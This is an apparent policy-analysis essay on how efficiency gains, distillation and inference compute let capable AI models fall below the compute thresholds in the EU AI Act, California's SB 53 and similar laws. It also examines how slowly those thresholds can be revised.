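Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute researchers used to develop 36 pre-training innovations. Meta used these innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek used them in DeepSeek-V3, and some were inherited from the two models' predecessors. For each innovation, Barnett estimated the compute for every model trained in the paper that introduced it, added up the results, and recorded the combined speed of the chips.

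The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer ran on a machine with eight chips and took about 4 × 10^19 operations, which is 1/250,000 of the European threshold for a single model. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations, because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics and testing them took only a few steps. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a way to divide a model's training among many chips, needed chips with a combined speed about 600 times that of the transformer team's machine.

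Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a strict compute limit. A cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2 would have allowed about half of them, as would a cap of eight H100 chips, a single server's worth. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

This is the best evidence that a shortage of experiment compute wouldn't stop the loop, but it has two large gaps. The estimates include only the experiments reported in the papers, not failed attempts or later tests of whether a method still helps in large models. The count also treats all innovations as equal, although Gundlach and colleagues found that a few account for most of the gain. The transformer fits easily under both caps, but most of its benefit appeared only in much larger runs, so discovering a method can take far less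 compute than finding out that it is worth using.

For innovations that took a substantial number of operations, that number grew 2.5× a year. If that continues, the median will reach 10^24 operations by 2028, and a fixed stock of chips could become a constraint. But the growth may partly reflect the hardware researchers had rather than what they needed, since those with more hardware also used more operations. Barnett expects that under a tight limit, researchers would run smaller experiments, stop them sooner and look for different kinds of ideas.

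### Waiting for training runs

A new model can't help with research until its training is finished, and pre-training a leading model can take months. If every round of the loop includes such a wait, the rounds can't get much shorter. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. After a 30-fold gain, for example, a developer could make the next run a third as long and still get a tenfold improvement in effective compute. Post-training and better tools can also improve a model without a new pre-training run. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

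Shorter training runs would make it easier to stay below compute thresholds, because a fixed number of chips performs fewer operations in less time. If a developer's chips perform 10^26 operations in 100 days, any run of less than ten days stays below the European threshold of 10^25. A laboratory that trained each new model in less time than the last could therefore keep improving its models while using fewer operations for each one.

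Other delays are harder to avoid. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a robot factory. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements one after another. AI experiments also contain steps that depend on earlier ones, and a million AI researchers would need some way to avoid duplicating each other's work.

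Trammell therefore adds a limit on how much research can usefully happen at the same time. If better tools and coordination raise this limit as fast as AI labour grows, the usual condition for an explosion, an r above 1, still applies. If they raise it more slowly, an r above 1 is necessary but not sufficient: the explosion may be slower, or research may settle at a faster but steady pace. Nobody has measured how fast the limit rises. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, and recording when extra agents stop helping.

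### Gains that depend on larger runs

A different problem is that scale-dependent innovations may make past progress a poor guide to a world with fixed compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example. Researchers discover a method that saves only 1.1× at first, but saves 4× after the industry scales up its training runs a thousandfold. An analyst who credits the whole 4× to research overestimates r, because in a software intelligence explosion the runs wouldn't grow and the saving would stay near 1.1×.

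Davidson accepts the argument but thinks the effect is small, because AI companies probably measure their progress over short periods. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026, and the old methods would have needed 10^26 to match the newer model. The measured gain is 3.3×. Testing the 2026 methods at the 2025 size removes the effect of scale. If the old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match the resulting model, the gain is 2.5×. If the company measures every few months, its training runs grow less between measurements, so the two figures are closer.

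Even in this example, going from 3.3× to 2.5× lowers the growth rate of efficiency by about a quarter on the logarithmic scale that r uses. That correction would leave an r of 1.5 above 1, but would reduce an r of 1.07 to about 0.8. Tadepalli's estimate already partly allows for this, since a sixth of its weight comes from gains that don't depend on scale.

Davidson's reply also applies only to measurements made inside companies. Public estimates, such as the one by Ho and colleagues, cover more than a decade in which training runs grew enormously, so they probably have much more of this bias.

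### How much warning regulators get

Compute thresholds become less effective even if the loop never becomes self-sustaining. The next table shows how long it takes for the compute needed for a fixed capability to fall tenfold and a hundredfold. The first row assumes that efficiency doubles every six months, which is Eth and Davidson's estimate of the pace in early 2025. The other rows use their scenario in which AI has taken over all software research and software quality first doubles in one month. These rows assume that each doubling halves the training compute needed.

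| Case | Tenfold fall | Hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Steady progress, no acceleration | 20 months | 40 months |
| Full automation, r = 0.7 (progress slows) | 5 months | 18 months |
| Full automation, r = 1 (progress stays steady) | 3.3 months | 6.6 months |
| Full automation, r = 3 (explosion) | 2.1 months | 2.6 months |

Even if progress stays steady, a model that needs ten times the threshold compute today could be trained below the threshold in under two years. Full automation shortens this to a few months whether r is above or below 1, because a huge new supply of research labour speeds up progress at first, even if the effect fades. With an r of 0.7, software still improves about 30-fold in the first ten months.

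The value of r matters more for what comes next. If progress slows, regulators who missed the first tenfold fall have about another year before the second, but in an explosion they have about two weeks at most. These times apply to the laboratory that makes the discoveries. Other developers would lag until its methods leaked or they worked them out independently, which gives regulators some extra time if they know what the laboratory has found.

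The two outcomes would be easy to confuse early on. After a first doubling in 30 days, the second would take 41 days with an r of 0.7 and 19 days with an r of 3. A regulator would need to measure efficiency every few weeks to notice the difference, and at present even the yearly rate of improvement is uncertain by a factor of several.

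## How a capable model ends up below a compute threshold

Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability. How soon that amount falls below a threshold depends on how far above the threshold it starts and how fast it falls.

### When the requirement reaches the threshold

Let C0 be the number of operations a capability takes today, and g the factor by which that number shrinks each year. After t years the capability takes C0 / g^t operations, which equals the threshold T when

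t = ln(C0 / T) / ln(g)

Suppose a worrying ability takes 5 × 10^26 operations today, and the threshold is the European one of 10^25. The compute required must then fall 50-fold to reach the threshold, and ln(50) is about 3.9. The table gives the wait for three values of g. The first and last are the ends of the range that Barnett cites for the yearly fall in compute. The final column instead uses 10^26, the threshold in the rescinded American order.

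| g | ln(g) | Wait if T = 10^25 | Wait if T = 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.10 | 3.6 years | 1.5 years |
| 9 | 2.20 | 1.8 years | 9 months |
| 60 | 4.09 | 1 year | 5 months |

The middle row assumes progress twice as fast as in the first. Doubling the pace squares g, from 3 to 9, because the requirement is divided by three twice a year instead of once. Squaring g doubles its logarithm, which halves the wait. If progress speeds up only after the first year, so that g is 3 for that year and 9 afterward, the total wait is 2.3 years, and a legislature that had planned for 3.6 loses more than a year.

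An error in C0 affects the wait less than an error in g does. If the ability takes twice as many operations as regulators think, the wait grows by only 18%, whereas lowering g from 60 to 3 makes it almost four times as long.

The formula gives the earliest date on which a developer with the best methods could train such a model below the threshold. Whether anyone does so depends on who has those methods and what they use them for.

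### Access and performance

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of rising efficiency. The access effect is that a given capability takes less investment over time, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given investment buys a better model over time, which helps everyone, including the leaders. Both ideas come from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker et al., 2020), which applied them to training data.

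Pilz and colleagues illustrate the effects with a large developer, a medium one and an individual, who gain the same capability one after another. The table gives a version with invented numbers. The capability takes 5 × 10^26 operations in year 0, and g is 3. For each new model, the leader uses 10^27 operations, a follower 10^25 and a university group 10^23. The last three columns give the effective compute of those runs, in year-0 operations.

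| Year | Compute needed for the capability | Leader | Follower | University group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^27 | 1 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 5.6 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^27 | 9 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^23 |
| 4 | 6.2 × 10^24 | 8.1 × 10^28 | 8.1 × 10^26 | 8.1 × 10^24 |
| 8 | 7.6 × 10^22 | 6.6 × 10^30 | 6.6 × 10^28 | 6.6 × 10^26 |

The leader has the capability from the start. The follower has it by year 4 and the university group by year 8, and neither uses more than 10^25 operations. Yet the leader's effective compute is a hundred times the follower's in every row.

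Pilz and colleagues measure efficiency per dollar, which combines better methods with cheaper chips. They cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years. Cheaper chips and better methods both widen access. But cheaper chips let more developers afford a run of 10^25 operations, so more of them cross the compute threshold and have to notify a regulator, whereas better methods let developers build an equally capable model without crossing it.

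### How much the leaders' behaviour helps

The performance effect is the best argument against worrying about this. If leading developers spend their gains on stronger models, they stay above the threshold, and new capabilities, including dangerous ones, appear first in models that regulators already know about. History supports this. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later, even though training methods had improved. GPT-4 was also the first model to pass 10^25 operations. Pilz and colleagues conclude that oversight of the largest developers addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time".

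The length of that time depends on the followers. Pilz and colleagues point out that society can use the gap between the first dangerous model and its imitators to prepare, for instance by using the leaders' models to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. If the imitators train below the threshold, the gap is t in the formula. Companies could fix a lot of software in 3.6 years, but one year is much tighter, especially for hospitals and utilities that replace their systems slowly.

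Followers don't get every improvement immediately. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training in detail but published almost nothing about GPT-4's, and other leading developers have become similarly secretive. New methods therefore spread mainly through leaks, people who change jobs and independent discovery, so g is lower for a follower than for the laboratory that makes the discoveries. AI research automation could reduce the protection this secrecy provides, because a follower who can download a model only a few months behind the best can use it as a research assistant.

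Whether the leader's advantage protects anyone also depends on the danger. In a contest between attack and defence, the defender with the better model may win, so the danger depends on how the attacker's model compares with the best. Other dangers begin at a fixed level of ability, and even a leader a hundred times ahead offers little protection against them. Pilz and colleagues give the example of proteins, where even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

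In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) found that an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, could cheaply turn published security fixes for a popular browser into working attacks before users had received the update. Having a stronger closed model doesn't prevent these attacks, but faster updates would.

Barnett extends the idea of a fixed danger level to AI research, counting a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can't do much harm itself but can substantially help to develop one that can. That level of ability also gets cheaper to reach every year. A government that missed such a model during training would have to watch far more places to contain it afterwards, because training might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while the finished model can run on a cluster of only a few.

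Finally, a leading developer may train a small model so that it can run more copies of an AI researcher. On a fixed stock of chips, halving the number of active parameters roughly doubles the number of copies. Short training runs also let the developer use each improvement sooner. But small models can still take a lot of compute to train, because developers often train them on more text to make up for their size. A model with 16 billion active parameters would need about 104 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 operations. A leading developer whose small model falls below the threshold would probably still have a flagship above it, so regulators would know which developer to ask.

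### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation can let a particular developer get a capable model below the threshold sooner. The developer trains a smaller model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The student needs less training than it would with ordinary text because the teacher's output leaves out most of the junk and spells out steps that human writers skip. If the developer has the teacher's parameters, the student can also learn from the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which contains more information than the one token that appears in the text.

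Suppose the teacher has a trillion active parameters and the student has 20 billion. The student first trains on 20 trillion tokens of ordinary text and then on 4 trillion tokens that the teacher generated.

| Step | Operations |
|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 5 × 10^26 |
| Teacher writes 4 trillion tokens | 8 × 10^24 |
| Student trains on ordinary text | 2.4 × 10^24 |
| Student trains on the teacher's tokens | 4.8 × 10^23 |

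The student's own training takes 2.9 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the European threshold. Adding the operations the teacher used to generate the training text brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25, just above the threshold. A rule would therefore cover this student only if it counted the operations used to generate training data. If it also counted the teacher's training, nearly every distilled model would be above the threshold, including tiny ones.

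Price limits how much a follower can copy this way. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, a 2026 analysis, lists Kimi K3's price as $15 per million output tokens. At that price, four trillion tokens would cost $60 million, several times the $7 million that Heim and Koessler estimated for an entire training run of 10^25 operations. A follower would buy far fewer tokens and choose them carefully, or run an open-weight teacher on its own chips. The leader can use its own best model to teach its next small one at cost.

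The teacher model has to exist first, and its developer probably trained it above the threshold, so regulators may already know that the ability exists. But they wouldn't know how many student models have it.

### More computing per answer

A developer can also make up for a smaller training run with inference compute. The model might reason at greater length before it answers, or try the same problem many times and keep the best result. If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, the chance of at least one success in 300 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. Repeated attempts help only if the model's chance of success is above zero and something can recognise the right answer, such as a test that a program has to pass.

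*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 training operations if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it uses more inference compute. This hundredfold reduction is hypothetical, not measured, and is ten times larger than the advantage that early reasoning models showed on hard science and mathematics questions.

A saving of that size, if possible, would suit some users much better than others. In the next example, the small model uses a thousand times as many tokens per answer to match the large one.

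| | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 400 billion | 20 billion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 10^26 | 10^24 |
| Tokens per answer | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Operations per answer | 8 × 10^14 | 4 × 10^16 |

The small model takes 9.9 × 10^25 fewer operations to train than the larger one but uses about 3.9 × 10^16 more for each answer, so it needs less compute in total until it has given about 2.5 billion answers. A chatbot with a billion daily users would pass that number within three days, so its owner has good reason to train the larger model. A group with ten thousand hard problems to solve, such as a research laboratory or a team of attackers, would use less compute with the small model, and the training run for that model would be well below the threshold.

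According to Ansari, the thresholds in the EU's AI Act and the former American order don't account for inference compute. Barnett adds that dangerous amounts of inference may need a large cluster, which governments could already be watching. But in the example, ten thousand answers take 4 × 10^20 operations. A single chip with a top speed of 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% of that speed, would finish them in under two weeks. Whether Barnett's point holds depends on how many answers it takes to do harm.

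Inference compute can also feed back into training. When a model has reached a good answer through long inference, a developer can train the next model to give that answer quickly. The successor's training run then stays small because much of the compute was used during its predecessor's inference, and inference can no longer be separated from distillation. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, by genaiassembling, says Moonshot AI treats compute before and after deployment as two separate ways to improve a model. It adds that until K3, open-weight developers had moved fast on compute after deployment but barely on compute before it.

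### The open-weight models of 2026

The best open-weight models are a good test of this, because they come from followers, who often publish enough to estimate training compute. The usual formula of six operations per active parameter per token is good enough for these models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the same formula and estimates that the operations it leaves out, which relate tokens to one another, were about 2% of the total in the model's pre-training.

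For two of the models in the table, the compute comes from published token counts. For the others, it is what they would have used if their developers had trained them on as many tokens as DeepSeek's largest V4 model.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 FLOP | Pre-training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 16 billion | 104 trillion | 4.3 × 10^24 (45 trillion tokens) |
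| DeepSeek-V4, largest model | 49 billion | 34 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 (33 trillion tokens) |
| Amazon Ergo | 55 billion | 30 trillion | 1.1 × 10^25 if 33 trillion tokens |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 16 trillion | 2.1 × 10^25 if 33 trillion tokens |

Kimi has not disclosed how many tokens, chips or chip-hours K3's main training run took. Its predecessor, *Kimi K2*, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, and the same amount would bring K3 to 9.7 × 10^24 operations. Slightly more would take K3 past the European threshold of 10^25, so it is probably above that. Reaching 10^26 would take 160 trillion tokens, about five times as many as DeepSeek used, so K3 is very probably below that level.

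The European threshold therefore falls in the middle of this group, and whether a model is above or below it can depend on how compute is counted. If post-training made up a fifth of the total compute for DeepSeek's largest V4 model, as in one estimate for the company's R1, the total would be 1.2 × 10^25. A threshold of 10^26 would probably miss all four models.

K3 also shows that the performance effect, in which developers use efficiency gains to build stronger models, holds for some followers as well as for leaders. Instead of using its 2.5-fold efficiency gain to reproduce K2 with less compute, Kimi built a model with more than three times as many active parameters. If K3 did train on 33 trillion tokens, its training compute was about seven times K2's and its effective compute about 17 times. K2 was below the European threshold, and K3 is most likely above it. The clearest examples of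 developers using efficiency gains to reduce compute are small models like DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which matched its much larger relative on some tests with less than half the compute.

Open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of AI progress. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor to K3 with 3 trillion parameters. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores even earlier with private models.

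Other measures give longer gaps. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model in cybersecurity scored about as well as the top closed models from six to seven months earlier. Barry identifies that model as GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Moonshot has since released K3.1 Pro's parameters, so the gap may have changed. An earlier comparison on 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, which are harder to tune a model for.

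A short lag doesn't by itself show that the compute needed has fallen sharply. K3 was 95 days behind when its parameters came out. If its training took 2.1 × 10^25 operations and the closed model it matched took 10^26, the compute needed would have fallen at a rate of more than 400× a year, which is hard to believe. If the closed model took 4 × 10^25, the rate would be about 13×, well within the published estimates for followers. Since the leading companies don't publish their training compute, regulators can learn from the lag how soon an ability spreads, but not how small a training run it requires.

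DeepSeek's history shows that the lag can change quickly without much extra training compute. The final training run of DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, cost an estimated $5.576 million. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour and the speed in the European Commission's worked example, this would buy about 5 × 10^24 operations, or half the threshold. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts V3 9.8 months behind the closed frontier, the widest gap in that comparison. A month later, DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 trained to reason at length. R1 was 130 days, or about four months, behind by Raschka's measure. The two figures come from different indices, but much of the change probably reflects post-training and longer reasoning. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind at its release, but its training used nearly four times the threshold.

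Once developers release such a model, other people can use it without training anything. Regulators may have known about the original training run, but a threshold on training compute doesn't apply to someone who downloads the model.

### Drift and avoidance

A capable model can end up below a compute threshold unintentionally, through drift, or through deliberate avoidance. In drift, a developer chooses the size of a training run to suit its budget, chips and customers, and better methods let that run produce an ability that used to require more compute. Penalties can't prevent drift because nobody has broken a rule. In deliberate avoidance, the developer makes the run smaller than it otherwise would have in order to stay below the threshold.

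Under the formula, a developer that stops at T when it could have used C falls behind the best model it could have built by roughly ln(C / T) / ln(g) years of progress. If g is 3, a developer planning 1.2 × 10^25 operations falls about two months behind by staying below the European threshold. Avoidance may be tempting if safety tests and paperwork would delay the release by longer than that. A developer planning 5 × 10^26 operations would fall 3.6 years behind, which would ruin a company that sells the best model on the market. A higher g shortens the delay, but the larger model still has 50 times the effective compute when customers compare the two. Leading developers therefore have little reason to keep their best models below the threshold, and the temptation is greatest for developers just above it.

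Regulators can't tell from one model whether its developer stayed below the threshold on purpose. DeepSeek-V4 is 3% below the threshold, but this doesn't establish its developer's motive, particularly as counting post-training compute may put it above. If deliberate avoidance were common, unusually many models would be just below the threshold and unusually few just above it, but there are too few large models with published compute to test this.

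Once the compute needed for a given ability falls below the threshold, a developer that wants only that ability gives up nothing by staying under the threshold. It has no reason to train a larger model, whether or not it knows about the rule.

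## What the laws count and how their thresholds are revised

A law can cover a capable model whose main training run stays below the compute threshold. It might count compute used outside that run, such as for generating synthetic data. Regulators might lower the threshold or apply the rules to that model individually. But changing a rule takes time, while the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling.

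### The European presumption

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk. That threshold was unchanged in the official text as of 27 July 2026, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. The model's developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, whatever the company's revenue. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that don't comply, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

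Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer whose model exceeds the threshold can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that the model is not among the most advanced, but not by relying on safeguards it has added. A model below the threshold also belongs in the systemic-risk class if it matches the best models. However, its developer doesn't have to notify the Commission, so the Commission would have to discover the model itself. At present, only the compute threshold and some large modifications of existing models trigger the duty to notify.

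The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", and the Commission does not read this as a fixed level of ability. Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10^24 operations to train a model that finds software flaws as well as the best model of two years ago. The new model is below the threshold and is not among the most advanced today, so it may fall outside the class even if it could do as much harm as the older one.

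A lower threshold of 10^23 operations helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, can request. This could give regulators information about models between 10^23 and 10^25. But developers of free and open-source models don't have to keep this documentation unless the model poses a systemic risk, and several of the best open-weight models are close to 10^25. The exemption depends on the licence. For example, a developer that requires a separate agreement from companies with many users doesn't qualify.

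### What goes into the European total

The Commission's general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. This includes compute used for post-training and for generating any synthetic data that the public can't access. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the operations used to generate all 100.

This rule can determine whether a distilled model is above the threshold. In the earlier example, training the student model took 2.9 × 10^24 operations, and generating four trillion tokens for it with the teacher model took another 8 × 10^24.

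| How the developer handles the teacher's text | Operations that count |
|---|---|
| Keeps it private and uses all of it | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Keeps it private and discards nine tenths of what the teacher writes | 8.3 × 10^25 |
| Publishes it | 2.9 × 10^24 |

The last row follows from the Commission's exception for public synthetic data, made because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. A developer could therefore bring its model below the threshold by publishing the teacher's text, but competitors could then train on it too.

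The teacher's training never counts, and neither does the training of reward models, which score a model's answers during post-training. As a compromise, the rule for distillation does count the teacher's output, because otherwise a developer could move much of the work into the teacher.

Developers also don't have to count compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans". The Commission's examples are failed experiments with synthetic data and exploratory research that leads to more efficient training techniques. It is unclear how the "learnt by humans" condition applies when AI systems run the experiments and apply the lessons. If an agent tests 10,000 training recipes and passes the best one to the final run, humans may not have learnt anything, and a strict reading would count the compute used for all 10,000 tests. That could add a lot to the total, since Epoch AI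 estimates that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. But the Commission's example of research into more efficient techniques suggests that it meant to exclude such work, whether humans or AI systems do it.

The guidelines also let a developer use any estimation method that it believes is accurate to within 30%. The pre-training estimate for DeepSeek's largest V4 model was 9.7 × 10^24 operations, so the true figure could be as high as 1.26 × 10^25 and still be within the permitted margin.

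A different gap appears when one company builds on another's model. The second company normally takes on a developer's duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose it downloads a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations and adds 2.9 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning. The total is 1.19 × 10^25, but the addition is just under a third of the original compute. The original developer doesn't have to count other companies' work, and the second company hasn't legally become the model's developer, so neither has to report the total. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications meet the one-third test today and expects more to meet it as post-training grows.

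### California and the states that followed

California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer (California Legislature, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models*, 2025). The definition doesn't mention synthetic data or distillation.

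| Source of compute | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and post-training | Counts | Counts |
| Writing private synthetic data | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Training a teacher model | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |
| Experiments that people learn from | Don't count | Not mentioned |

SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model above the threshold. When the developer releases the model, it must publish a short report on the model's uses and restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger, it must report the incident to a suitable authority within 24 hours.

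The heavier duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also send the state a summary, every three months by default, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their frontier models internally.

Efficiency gains can undermine both the revenue condition and the compute condition. A start-up with little revenue could train a model above 10^26 operations and have only the lighter duties. A large company's model below 10^26 does not count as a frontier model, even if the company uses thousands of copies of it for AI research. The summaries of internal risk would then cover the company's flagship but could leave out the smaller model that does most of the research. The legislature seems to have expected such problems,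 since it acknowledges in its findings that models from smaller companies, or ones "behind the frontier", may become dangerous and require further legislation.

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Bommasani and colleagues noted in 2025 that legislators in both states were considering bills with such audits.

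### Washington after the 2023 order

According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, the American executive order of October 2023 was the first government measure with a compute threshold. President Trump revoked the order when he took office, and no federal threshold has replaced it. In June 2026, a new executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before their release. That month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for a few weeks. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

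The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials select models by training compute, by test results or case by case. Selecting models case by case would avoid an outdated threshold, but a developer couldn't work out in advance whether its next model would qualify.

### Who can change the European number

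The Commission can amend the European threshold through a delegated act, a measure that changes specified parts of a law without the full legislative procedure. Under Article 51, the Commission "shall" do this when necessary, and possible reasons include algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes this as a statutory duty. But the Commission decides when a change is necessary, and the Act sets no date for reviewing the threshold.

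Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, kept this procedure. None of its 43 changes to the Act alters the articles on systemic risk or the criteria for designating models. Designation depends on staff who can find and assess models, and the Omnibus requires the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources.

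The European Commission may update the threshold so that it "continues to single out the most advanced models", according to its question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The Commission could change the number or add further thresholds. As training runs grow, it would tend to raise the number to keep singling out the most advanced models, but it would need a lower number to catch efficient ones.

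The Commission can also change what counts towards the total by rewriting its guidelines. This is quicker because the guidelines are not binding and Parliament has no vote on them. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes that in 2025 the Commission raised the lower threshold, for general-purpose models, from 10^22 to 10^23 operations between the draft and the final version. The consultation opened on 22 April and the final text came out on 18 July. The Commission could also revise the guidelines to count the compute used to train a teacher model towards a distilled model's total, which would bring many distilled models above 10^25 operations without changing that threshold. Developers could challenge such a change, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

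### Designating a single model

The Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's preamble, explains that the model must have capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of models that meet the threshold. The Commission weighs criteria such as the model's size, data, number of users, autonomy and access to tools. The developer takes on the extra duties once the Commission informs it of the decision and can ask for a reassessment after six months.

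Designation is the European Union's best way to cover a capable model with a small training run, because the Commission can look at what the model does. An efficient model could still look harmless on some of the criteria, because *Annex XIII* begins its list with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data and the amount of compute, and such a model may score low on two or three of these. The Commission can amend the criteria by delegated act under *Article 52*.

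The European Commission has not treated work on the systemic-risk criteria as urgent. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note from early in the year listed a review of the compute threshold as a priority for 2026 but ranked work on the criteria lower. A year earlier, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) had warned that distillation and reinforcement learning were undermining the threshold, and described the Commission as under-resourced. A better threshold saves staff time because developers above it have to notify the Commission themselves, while each designation requires officials to find a model, collect evidence and defend their decision.

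### Revising the American state laws

In California, the Department of Technology advises the legislature on whether the law still covers the right companies. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, the first advice is due in 2027 and should reflect technological developments and scientific literature, among other things. The department can't change the threshold on its own, so each revision needs a new bill.

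An earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have given California a faster way to revise its compute threshold. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would have set the threshold from 2027. But the bill would have covered newly trained models only if their training compute cost more than $100 million. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, a run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, so the bill would not have covered a model just above the compute threshold.

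Changing a number or definition in the New York or Illinois statute would normally also require a new act, unless the legislature has delegated that power. If the three states revise their laws at different times, a model could be covered in one state and exempt in another.

### How far efficiency moves during a revision

If the compute needed for an ability falls by a factor of g each year, it falls by a factor of g^(m/12) during a revision that takes m months. The next table shows this fall for each route at 3× a year and at 9× a year, the rate if two years of progress happen in one.

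Only the estimate for the guidelines is based directly on experience. The estimate for a delegated act allows six to twelve months for drafting and consultation, then three to six for objections. The Digital Omnibus became law about eight months after the Commission proposed it in November 2025, but the proposal mentions several earlier rounds of consultation, so a year is a more realistic total. The Californian estimate assumes that the legislature passes a bill in the year it gets the department's advice or the year after. The estimate for a designation is a guess.

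| Route | Time | Fall in compute needed at 3× a year | Fall at 9× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Commission guidelines | 3 months | 1.3× | 1.7× |
| Designation of one model | 3–6 months | 1.3–1.7× | 1.7–3× |
| Delegated act | 9–18 months | 2.3–5.2× | 5.2–27× |
| Amendment of the AI Act, at the Omnibus's pace | 12 months | 3× | 9× |
| New Californian statute | 12–24 months | 3–9× | 9–81× |

Suppose the Commission starts work on a delegated act to cover an ability that takes 10^25 operations. If the act takes 18 months to apply, the ability will by then take about 1.9 × 10^24 operations, or 3.7 × 10^23 at the faster rate. A threshold of 10^25 would therefore be about 5 or 27 times too high on the day it took effect.

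*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) cites the delegated act as a way to revise thresholds quickly. A delegated act is faster than many laws, but the Omnibus suggests that ordinary legislation can be about as fast when governments are in a hurry. Political will may therefore matter more than the choice of procedure.

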